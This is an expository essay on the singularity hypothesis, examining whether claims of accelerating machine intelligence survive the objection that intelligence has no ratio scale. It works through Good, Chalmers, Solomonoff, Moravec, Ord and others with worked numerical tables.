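# Restating the singularity hypothesis without a scale of intelligence

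## The singularity hypothesis and the objection that intelligence has no scale

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving artificial intelligence will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate, until it far exceeds human beings and fundamentally changes human history. The core of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one, which could do the same. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the idea in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word in a 2005 book.

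Some writers have since used the word for any technological change too fast to foresee, and a few for a literal date at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took the core sense to be an explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

One objection to the singularity hypothesis concerns its meaning more than its truth. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what it would mean for something to be "ten times more intelligent" or for intelligence to grow exponentially. Defenders have answered by restating the hypothesis in terms of things people can count or compare, such as thinking speed, shares of tasks or amounts of research labour.

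### What the hypothesis claims

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) splits the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a break in human history that this growth causes. In the best-known version, which Thorstad targets, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and it grows because the agents improve themselves.

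Growth can accelerate in a relative or an absolute sense. Growth rates are usually relative, measured as a percentage, so going from 1 unit to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. An absolute rate is a number of units per year, so going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, since its percentage rate is constant. It can also be slow. Thorstad points out that at 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. Most people who model an intelligence explosion therefore choose something steeper, usually hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

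If things go well, defenders expect the break in history to produce machines that could upload every living person as a digital simulation, and if things go badly, machines that could make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will.

Authors differ on how far intelligence would have to grow for a singularity. Good's threshold was a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Chalmers defined superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In 2012, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set a minimum of 100 to 1,000 times the human level, and Thorstad's summary also puts machines "orders of magnitude" above the average person. Each description requires a different kind of measurement.

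### Order, gaps and multiples

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal. The runner in second place may be a tenth of a second or an hour behind the winner, and numbering the places 1, 5 and 90 would give the same information. Any change of numbers that keeps the order is a legitimate rescaling. The claim that a machine surpasses every human needs only an order, although Good's word "far" requires more.

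An interval scale also lets us compare the sizes of gaps. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention; in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Chalmers's mouse comparison compares two gaps, so it needs at least an interval scale, as does the claim that intelligence is accelerating in the absolute sense.

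A ratio scale, such as those for length and time, has a true zero and a unit. Claims about ratios, such as "twice as much", "orders of magnitude" or a percentage rate of growth, are meaningful only on a ratio scale. Two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod, so "twice as long" would keep its meaning even if people recorded lengths as logarithms. Nobody has found a comparable operation for intelligence. IQ scores do not provide one, because testers set the average at 100 by convention and work out the other scores from where a person ranks among the people tested.

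A toy example shows how much this matters. Suppose a laboratory builds one machine a year for four years, and the machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a test. Someone else reports the base-two logarithm of the score, which goes up by one each time the score doubles. A third person raises two to the power of the score, and a fourth takes the logarithm twice.

| Machine | Score | Logarithm of score | Two to the power of score | Logarithm taken twice |
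|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| Year 3 | 8 | 3 | 256 | 1.58 |
| Year 4 | 16 | 4 | 65,536 | 2 |

All four columns rank the machines in the same order, and the machines' abilities are the same in each. Yet progress is exponential in the first column of numbers, steady in the second, far faster than exponential in the third and slowing in the fourth. The year 4 machine is eight times as intelligent as the year 1 machine by the first column, four times by the second and 16,384 times by the third. If intelligence is only ordinal, there is no fact about which of these ratios is right.

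Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that computer chess has improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially.

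Measures of general AI progress behave the same way. The research group Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, reports a linear rise over time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead estimates a time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has grown exponentially. When Epoch AI launched its index, each five extra points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so gains of 5, 10 and 15 points corresponded to horizons about 2, 4 and 8 times as long. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI's analysts took the logarithm of the time horizon to make it approximately linear.

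Epoch acknowledges that the zero and unit of its index are arbitrary. It set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch treats equal gaps between scores as equally impressive, at least in theory. This amounts to claiming an interval scale, but Epoch does not claim that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) is less careful. It extrapolates a seven-month doubling trend to AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030", though it acknowledges that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. The same forecast is a little over twelve doublings, which are equal steps on a logarithmic scale. The trend line may be sound, but the paper treats a multiple of whatever doubled every seven months as a multiple of capability.

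### The scale objection

The scale objection is that claims about the growth of intelligence are empty because intelligence has no scale. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) wrote in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*: "If we measure intelligence in logspace, exponential growth is merely linear." Walsh called this a quibble and assumed for the rest of the paper that some "appropriate and reasonable scale" exists. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, put the objection first in their list of Walsh's arguments. They judged the list as a whole far from conclusive, but the specific replies they discuss address only his other points, such as the limits of raw speed.

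The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) thought the matter more serious in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom writes differential equations for intelligence, which treat it as a one-dimensional quantity with no practical ceiling. Davis expected Bostrom to defend this as a simplification, and replied that the argument depends heavily on it, so relaxing it makes the case for a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence much weaker. Davis granted that processing speed, brain size and memory are real quantities, but said that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and that there is no useful measure of intelligence even across animals.

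The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long worked on the risks of superintelligence, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom never said intelligence could be infinite. This fairly corrects Davis's wording, but it doesn't provide a unit of intelligence, and even a finite quantity needs a unit before anyone can say how fast it grows.

Chalmers saw the difficulty before either critic did. The argument in *The Singularity* rests on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. But proportions depend on the scale. Suppose that each machine in the table built the next. By the plain score, each successor is 100 percent better than its maker. By the logarithm, the successors are 100, 50 and then 33 percent better, which looks like diminishing returns. Chalmers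 accepted that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

His remedy was to admit only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. He also suggested defining the step from one generation to the next as a ratio, and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Without such definitions, an endless series of small steps might never add up to superintelligence. But a ratio presupposes the ratio scale that critics say is missing, and intuition is a poor source for one. People agree that a physicist is more intelligent than a mouse, but most would have no idea how to work out how many times more.

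Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept, and objects mostly to the singularity hypothesis's claims about growth rates, but the problem of scale still arises. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to hardware must say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad asks them to explain in what sense of "intelligence" this is true, and why intelligence in that sense should have the consequences the hypothesis needs. They could answer the first question by defining intelligence as transistor count, but the second would then be very hard to answer.

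The discussion so far has assumed that systems can at least be ranked by intelligence. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and there is no non-arbitrary way to weight the many goals and environments. For any formula that ranks a brilliant mathematical program above a competent household robot, an equally plausible formula reverses the ranking. Without a ranking there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis, so they conclude that intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially. This objection is stronger than Walsh's, and finding a unit for mathematical ability would not answer it.

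Still, the scale objection has limits. Ord proves that the most extreme kind of growth claim survives a change to a logarithmic scale. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too. Hyperbolic growth to infinity therefore still reaches infinity on a logarithmic scale, whereas exponential growth becomes linear. But the claim does not survive a change to a measure with a ceiling. If an AI system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity on a certain day, its percentage of correct answers merely reaches 100 that day, which is not strange. The result is also of modest use to defenders of the hypothesis, since Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite.

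The objection's more important limit is that a break in history consists of events, which do not depend on how intelligence is numbered. If the year 4 machine could seize control of a government, it could do so whether its score were 16 or 4. Showing that "exponential growth in intelligence" has no fixed meaning therefore does not show that nothing drastic will happen. Thorstad allows in a footnote that defenders may be able to rebuild their arguments without the concept of general intelligence.

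### Three tests for a restatement

A restatement of the hypothesis replaces intelligence with some other quantity or comparison. To serve the same purpose as the original, it has to pass three tests.

A claim passes the scale test if it still holds after rescaling. It can pass by using a quantity with a true zero and a unit, such as hours, dollars or numbers of researchers, or by relying on order alone. Chess strength passes, at least as a measure of winning, because a player with twice the strength has twice the odds against any given opponent.

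The new quantity passes the feedback test if it drives its own growth. Chess strength fails because a program that wins more games is no better at writing chess programs. Transistor counts rose enormously for fifty years, but human engineers did the work for most of that time, so the rise was not an intelligence explosion, however steep it was. Ord doubts that METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI can handle, would pass. A longer horizon seems unlikely to bring rapid cuts in the time between generations of AI.

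The reach test is whether growth in the quantity would produce far-superhuman systems and a break in history. Ord observes that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in METR's test suite. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Davis raised a broader doubt about whether greater ability brings greater power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's advantage over people to a human's advantage over a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a spectacular gain in power.

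Passing both the scale test and the reach test is hard. Quantities with the best units tend to be narrow, and they can rise without limit while important abilities are missing. Broadening a quantity to include those abilities requires deciding how to weight them, which is the problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

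## 1965 to 2003: surpassing humans at everything, and thinking faster

The earliest statement of the hypothesis needs less measurement than most later ones. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To apply this definition, we compare the machine with the best person at each activity, such as proving theorems or writing essays, without adding the results into a total.

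Comparing activity by activity also avoids the weighting problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, because a program that wins at everything ranks higher whatever the weights. But a machine with a single weakness doesn't qualify, however good it is at everything else. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) relaxes the requirement to "practically every field", which seems more sensible, but then someone has to decide how to divide up the fields and in how many of them a superintelligence may fall short.

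The word "far" is harder to interpret. In chess we can express a lead as the odds of winning, and in arithmetic we can time the machine and the human, but nobody has an equivalent measure for essays or scientific ideas. But Good's argument can start without the word.

### Where Good's argument uses a ratio

Chalmers explains why each machine in Good's series can design one better than itself. If people designed the first machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better machine than they could, and therefore one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successors. Each step depends only on one machine being better than another, not on how much better it is, so rescaling intelligence does not affect the argument.

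But these steps lead only to a series of machines, each better than the last. That order alone doesn't establish Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Suppose the machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine is better than its maker, yet none ever reaches 2. Walsh gives this pattern as an example of diminishing returns. Subtracting each score from 2 and dividing 1 by the result gives the same machines, in the same order, scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which double with every generation.

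*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, gives a similar example with chess. If perfect play has intelligence 1 and a program's intelligence approaches 1, changing the scale can make the program's intelligence go to infinity instead. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, because a program a thousandth closer to perfection is only slightly better. He may be right, but this is a judgement about which scale is natural, and nothing in Good's premises could support it.

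Good's argument also contains no durations. Good thought people would more likely than not build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but the argument would be equally valid if each design took a thousand years. The paper does give one ratio, in a passage quoted on organism.earth, where Good says computers would probably reach a pulse rate about a million times the brain's. Good didn't base the argument for an explosion on this ratio, and thought the machine would probably also need to be "ultraparallel".

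### The speed explosion

Later writers did build on thinking speed, which has a true ratio scale. A program gives the same answers in half the time on hardware that is twice as fast, and anyone can check this with a clock.

Ord gives a simple version of the argument, which he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because researchers keep working on it, and that AI researchers take over this work. After two years their own hardware is twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The total time in years is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

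Solomonoff's own model was different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, counted researchers rather than measuring how fast they think. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, including its artificial members, with the human community set at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on AI. The model has two equations:

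- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. Spending adds researchers at the current price of computing.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. The more researchers there are, the faster computing gets cheaper.

Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double *x* every four years, roughly the rate at the time. Together the equations give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Once *c* is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the rate at which it grows, and *c* becomes infinite at a finite date that depends on spending. If *R* is 1, meaning that one year's budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, this takes about four and a half years. At a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and at a hundredth more than 21.

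Solomonoff thought that a computer with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, and that the price would fall a thousandfold in forty years. Ten thousand such machines would then cost $100 million, and with spending of $10 million a year, his equations would reach infinity in about eleven years. He did not expect this to happen, since infinities usually mean that equations have stopped being valid. But he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, and compared the result to a century of inventions, from relativity to lasers, arriving in a single year. His argument restates the hypothesis in terms of research labour, which economists took up again forty years later.

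The version in terms of speed became well known through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on superintelligence. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay *Staring Into The Singularity* in an online post that November. Its central premise, which Hutter quotes, is that "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Subjective years are years as the researchers experience them, so researchers who run twice as fast experience two in one calendar year. Successive doublings therefore take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and 1.5 months of calendar time. In another post two weeks later, Yudkowsky defined "smartness" separately, in terms of what a mind finds obvious and what it can invent and comprehend, and so did not treat a doubling of speed as a doubling of intelligence.

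The premise is open to doubt, because chip research uses more than thought. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he guessed that giving Intel's engineers much faster computers might shorten the doubling time of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, from eighteen months to something like seventeen, because computing power was not the scarce resource. If the researchers were AIs, faster chips would speed up their thinking as well as their tools, but they would still have to wait for whatever else was scarce.

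### How fast the speed-up has to grow

The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of the optimism in these models was necessary. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he let *W* stand for the world's knowledge and *V* for computer speed, and assumed at first that each added unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so that *V* = e^*W*. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed is 1 when one unit of time remains before the critical date, 10 when a tenth remains and 100 when a hundredth remains.

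Moravec called the first assumption "surely too optimistic", because some discoveries make others obsolete and searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computation. So he weakened the assumption. If speed rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If speed rises with the square of knowledge, it still reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec justified the squared relationship by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

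*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) shows that growth only slightly faster than proportional is enough for a singularity. If a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *x* to the power 1.01, it becomes infinite after 100 units of time, compared with 1 unit when the power is 2. If it grows at the rate *x*(1 + log *x*), it rises as an exponential of an exponential but never becomes infinite. Squaring the factor in brackets brings back the singularity. Ord restates Moravec's result in terms of generations of machines. For a singularity, the *n*th generation has to be faster than the first by a factor greater than *n* × log *n* × log(log *n*) and so on. Doubling the speed every generation is far more than enough.

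The low threshold makes a speed explosion easier only if the assumptions behind the equations hold. In an online exchange in November 1999, which Robin Hanson (1999) quotes, Hal Finney objected that knowledge is unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more and more computers and people.

### The time around the loop

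Ord's correction is more general, because it applies however large the returns are. Somebody has to design, build and start using a better system before it can help produce the next one, but equations like Moravec's treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain in speed immediately contributed to the next. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time.

For a quantity to become infinite by some date, the loop must run infinitely many times before that date, since each pass adds only a finite amount. So the generation times must add up to a finite total. It isn't enough for them to shrink towards zero. Ord compares a case in which the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* units of time with one in which it takes 1/2ⁿ. Adding up the terms shows how different the two are:

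| Loops completed | Total time if the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* | Total time if the *n*th loop takes 1/2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | just under 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | just under 1 |

Loop times of 1/*n* and 1/2ⁿ both become as short as you like. With 1/*n*, the total time passes every limit, so only finitely many loops happen before any given date, but with 1/2ⁿ, infinitely many happen before time 1. Ord calls the requirement that infinitely many loops happen in a finite time the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes have the same feature. The other requirement is that the quantity would grow without limit if the loop ran forever.

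Exceeding one requirement does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* units of time, and each loop multiplies a system's ability *A* by 2 to the power *A*. Ability grows extremely fast, but it is finite on every date. Suppose instead that the *n*th loop takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/*n* to ability. Ability then becomes infinite after about 101 units of time, even though the first million loops raise it by only about 14.

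The 2, 1, ½ series meets the Zeno condition because each loop takes half as long as the one before, but this assumes that only thinking takes time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips takes decades, and improving pretraining, the long first stage of training an AI model, takes months. An AI system can revise its own scaffold, the software around the model, in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

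A minimum generation time prevents speed from becoming infinite in finite time but still allows very fast growth. If no generation of chips in the 2, 1, ½ series can take less than six months to manufacture, however fast its designers think, the first three doublings take 3.5 years and speed then doubles twice a year. By the end of the tenth year, 16 doublings have made computers 65,536 times as fast as at the start. Ord expects something similar for AI research as a whole, with growth accelerating while loops get shorter, then settling into a faster exponential, and finally levelling off. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which is not an explosion in any mathematical sense, would bring many of the same dangers.

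### What faster thinking would achieve

Speed easily meets the scale test, and faster thinking can lead to further gains in speed until something other than thought limits the rate. It is less clear how much speed alone can achieve. Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a system that only gets faster does not get more intelligent. On this definition, a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa.

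Walsh argues that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence. Adapting an idea of Vinge's, he writes that a faster-thinking dog is "still unlikely to play chess". Everitt and colleagues restate this more strongly, saying that no amount of speed would let a dog beat a decent human at chess. They think the possibility of brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, undermines the argument, and that an AI might gain from better mental representations as well as from speed.

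I think the first reply is the important one, because the speed explosion starts with AI researchers at the human level.

A dog cannot play chess, so thinking faster would not make it better at chess. A human-level mathematician who thinks a thousand times faster does a thousand years of mathematics in one, and beats every slower mathematician to any theorem that a human mind could find in that time. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the human advantage over animals partly as one of speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people run "what-if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. But this advantage came from a new ability to imagine outcomes before acting, which running an animal's brain faster would not obviously have produced. Hutter similarly observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs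 without being faster.

Hutter also asked who would notice a speed explosion in a simulated world of intelligent programs. If its owners sped up the whole simulation uniformly, the inhabitants would notice only if they could observe the outside world, where people would seem slower but no less intelligent. If the speed-up were hyperbolic, an endless future for the inhabitants would fit into a finite time outside. Outsiders could at first record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind until their recording equipment couldn't keep up. What they could still measure might look like noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. Hutter concluded that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion for observers inside or outside the simulation.

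That is an extreme case, since the fast thinkers have no effect on the slow world. The relevant case for a break in human history is one in which the AI speeds up and its surroundings do not. Hutter expects such an agent to make better decisions, because it can think longer about each observation. But it also receives fewer observations for each hour of its own thinking, and there may be a limit to what anyone can do with limited information.

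The forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes the experience of a mind running a million times faster than ours. A subjective year would pass about every thirty seconds, and light would seem to travel at about 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of a jetliner. By the same arithmetic, a one-day experiment would take more than 2,700 subjective years. The mind would therefore have its greatest advantage in work like mathematics, and much less in work that depends on growing cells or building factories. Ord's floor on generation times reflects the same limit, measured in ordinary time.

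Some activities also have a limit on how well they can be done. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player gains nothing from thinking faster. Perfect play exists in chess too, but it takes so much computation that speed keeps helping. During more than thirty years of exponential growth in computing capacity, computer chess ratings rose linearly, while playing strength, the measure that Ord prefers, rose exponentially. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) treats the linear rise in ratings as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but the exponential rise in playing strength makes chess weak evidence that speed helps little.

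Chalmers suggested combining the two explosions. If a machine can in two subjective years build another that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and this continues indefinitely, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four calendar years. Because speed doubles each time, infinitely many generations fit into those four years. By Ord's theorem, the gains in intelligence could be much smaller than 10 percent, as long as they add up without limit. If they halve each time, as in the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, intelligence never reaches 2. Measuring speed cannot show whether the gains in intelligence add up without limit.

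## 2010 to 2012: Chalmers's argument without the concept of intelligence

Chalmers added speed to the argument, but this left gains in intelligence as hard to measure as before. *The Singularity* also contains a version of the argument that doesn't use the concept of intelligence. Chalmers noted that many people doubt whether intelligence is a single thing. It may be a single thing in humans, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but machines need not show the same pattern. So he replaced intelligence with cognitive capacities, which are specific abilities on which we can compare systems.

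### Splitting intelligence into two abilities

Intelligence has two roles in Good's argument. Each machine uses it to build the next, and its growth makes the outcome important. Chalmers gave these roles to separate capacities, G and H. When G increases, the ability to build systems with G increases at least in proportion. H is an ability that people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then G should explode, and H with it.

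In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability, such as proving theorems. People can plausibly write programs that are better at programming than people are, and those programs could write still better ones. If better programmers also tend to be better at H, then H improves too.

Separating G from H is useful because most of the abilities that could change history are not self-amplifying. Chalmers mentions the capacities to do science, create weapons, take over the world, bring about peace and be happy. Being happy, for instance, does not make a system better at building happier systems. Such abilities explode only if they increase along with a self-amplifying one, which Chalmers thought more plausible for science than for happiness. He also allowed that G need not go together with H itself, only with the ability to create systems that have H. For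 example, a miserable designer could still know how to build happy systems.

### The formal argument

Chalmers defines a parameter as any function that gives each cognitive system a positive number. A parameter measures a capacity if it gives higher numbers to systems with more of that capacity. Only the order of the numbers has to be right, though Chalmers says one might also want their sizes to mean something. The argument then uses four definitions.

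- G′ of a system is the highest value of G among the systems it is able to create. If G is programming ability, G′ is the programming ability of the best programmer it could build.
- G strictly tracks H if having more G always means having more H, by at least the same factor. In symbols, whenever G(a) > G(b), then H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
- G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is a level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H.
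- G is self-amplifying relative to a system if that system can create one with more G than itself, and G strictly tracks G′ in all the systems downstream from it. A downstream system is one at the end of a chain of creations in which G rises at every step.

Chalmers argues from two premises, that G is self-amplifying relative to us and that G loosely tracks H in systems downstream from us. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels. A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war or a decision not to create them.

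Suppose people have a programming ability of 1 and can build a system with 1.1. The ratio of the two, δ, is 1.1. The new system has δ times as much G as people have, so by strict tracking it also has at least δ times as much G′. Since people could build a system with 1.1, the new system can build one with at least 1.21. Repeating this reasoning shows that the *n*th machine has a G of at least δⁿ. With δ at 1.1, a hundredfold increase in G takes 49 generations. Chalmers uses the illustration that a hundredfold increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, in which case 73 generations are enough.

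The argument depends mostly on strict tracking. Without it, people might build a system slightly better than themselves, and that system might be unable to build a better one.

Some of Chalmers's weaker assumptions would also support the argument. G needs to amplify itself only for the 49 or 73 generations. The tracking relations need to hold only within one type of system, perhaps a particular architecture, if each system of that type can create another of the same type. Or G and H can amplify each other, so that a system needs high values of both to build a successor with significantly higher values of both. This last assumption seems the most realistic, since building a better AI takes judgement about what to try as well as skill at writing code.

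The formal argument doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each generation improves by a constant factor, growth is exponential when generations take equal time, and its percentage rate rises only when they get shorter. In the version that uses intelligence, Chalmers bases his dates on an extra premise, that machines above the human level will run on much faster hardware than brains. So the version without intelligence still needs a premise like the speed explosion to imply a sudden break in history.

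Chalmers presented the idea in a talk before publishing it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers had moved from intelligence to an "unspecified quantity", connected by an unspecified function to an unspecified set of abilities. Pigliucci added that without measurement, we could not tell human-level AI from anything above it. In the published paper, Chalmers answers part of this by specifying what relations G and H must have and suggesting candidates for both. He does not say how to put numbers on programming ability, even though strict tracking is a claim about numbers.

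### Changing the scale

Strict tracking compares ratios, which have a fixed meaning only on a ratio scale. Suppose the scores of 2, 4, 8 and 16 for the four yearly machines measure programming ability, each machine built the best successor it could, and the fourth can build one that scores 32. The same ability can also be recorded as the base-two logarithm of the score G, or as 1 − 1/G, which can never reach 1.

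| Machine | G | G′ | Logarithm of G | Logarithm of G′ | 1 − 1/G | 1 − 1/G′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 3 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 4 | 5 | 0.938 | 0.969 |

On the plain score, G and G′ both double between machine 1 and machine 2, so strict tracking holds, as it does for every other pair. On the logarithmic measure, G again doubles, from 1 to 2, but G′ rises only from 2 to 3, a factor of 3/2, so strict tracking fails. It also fails on the bounded measure, where G rises by a half and G′ by a sixth.

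The logarithm still goes up by one every generation, so it eventually passes any number. Chalmers's conclusion is therefore true on this measure even though his premise is false. On the bounded measure, both his premise and his conclusion are false, although the machines are the same ones that doubled every year. If people score 0.5 and "far above the human level" means a hundred times as much, a machine would have to score 50 on a measure that stops at 1.

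Whether the series passes a particular machine doesn't depend on the scale. Suppose a rival machine has a G of 1,000. The tenth machine in the series has a G of 1,024, so it scores higher on the logarithmic measure (10 against 9.97) and on the bounded one (0.99902 against 0.999). A claim that doesn't depend on the scale can therefore name a machine, or a feat, and say that the series will pass it.

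Order alone can't establish that a series of improving machines will reach a particular level. From the order we know only that each machine can build a better one, which is also true of machines that score 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on without ever reaching 2. If we relabel those scores as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the machines satisfy strict tracking, and by Chalmers's argument G rises without limit. But a machine with an old score of 2 would need an infinite score on the new measure, so the series still never reaches that level.

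If every machine in a series can build a better one, we can always label the machines 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and say that G doubles every generation. The premise that G is self-amplifying is therefore almost trivial if we may choose the measure afterwards. To make it informative, we have to fix a target first, such as the programming ability a system would need to run a laboratory without people. Then we can ask whether some measure assigns the target a finite value and has each machine exceed its maker by at least a fixed factor until the series reaches the target. If such a measure exists, the series will pass the target however we relabel the machines. But finding out would require evidence about how good a successor each machine can build, and in 2010 there was none for systems above the human level.

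The link between G and H is less fragile, because loose tracking does not compare ratios. Suppose every system with a programming ability above 1,000 can prove a certain theorem. The threshold becomes 9.97 if we switch to logarithms and 0.999 on the bounded measure, but the same systems are above it. Chalmers can therefore connect programming to reasoning without a unit for either, provided he describes the level of reasoning by what a system at that level can do. His own definition is stricter because it requires H to pass every number, which a percentage of correct answers cannot do. Restricting the claim to a named feat removes this problem.

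Loose tracking doesn't establish whether G will reach the threshold, though, and it allows H to follow very slowly. Suppose that G doubles every month and that H is the logarithm of the logarithm of G, both in base two. G loosely tracks H, since H eventually passes any number. But H reaches 10 after about 85 years, and 20 after more than 87,000 years. If the feat that matters needs an H of 20, this growth is too slow to call an explosion. Loose tracking therefore doesn't support Chalmers's statement that H "will explode with it".

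### What could prevent an explosion

Chalmers sorted the ways his argument could fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Structural obstacles prevent any interesting ability from amplifying itself. Correlation obstacles arise when an ability does amplify itself but is not connected to others that matter. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which stop systems from using the abilities they have.

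Chalmers described three structural obstacles. Humans may be near the upper limit of what is possible, though he thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to it. People may be unable to build anything better than themselves. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10 percent improvement leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Multiplied together, these gains level off about 21 percent above the starting point.

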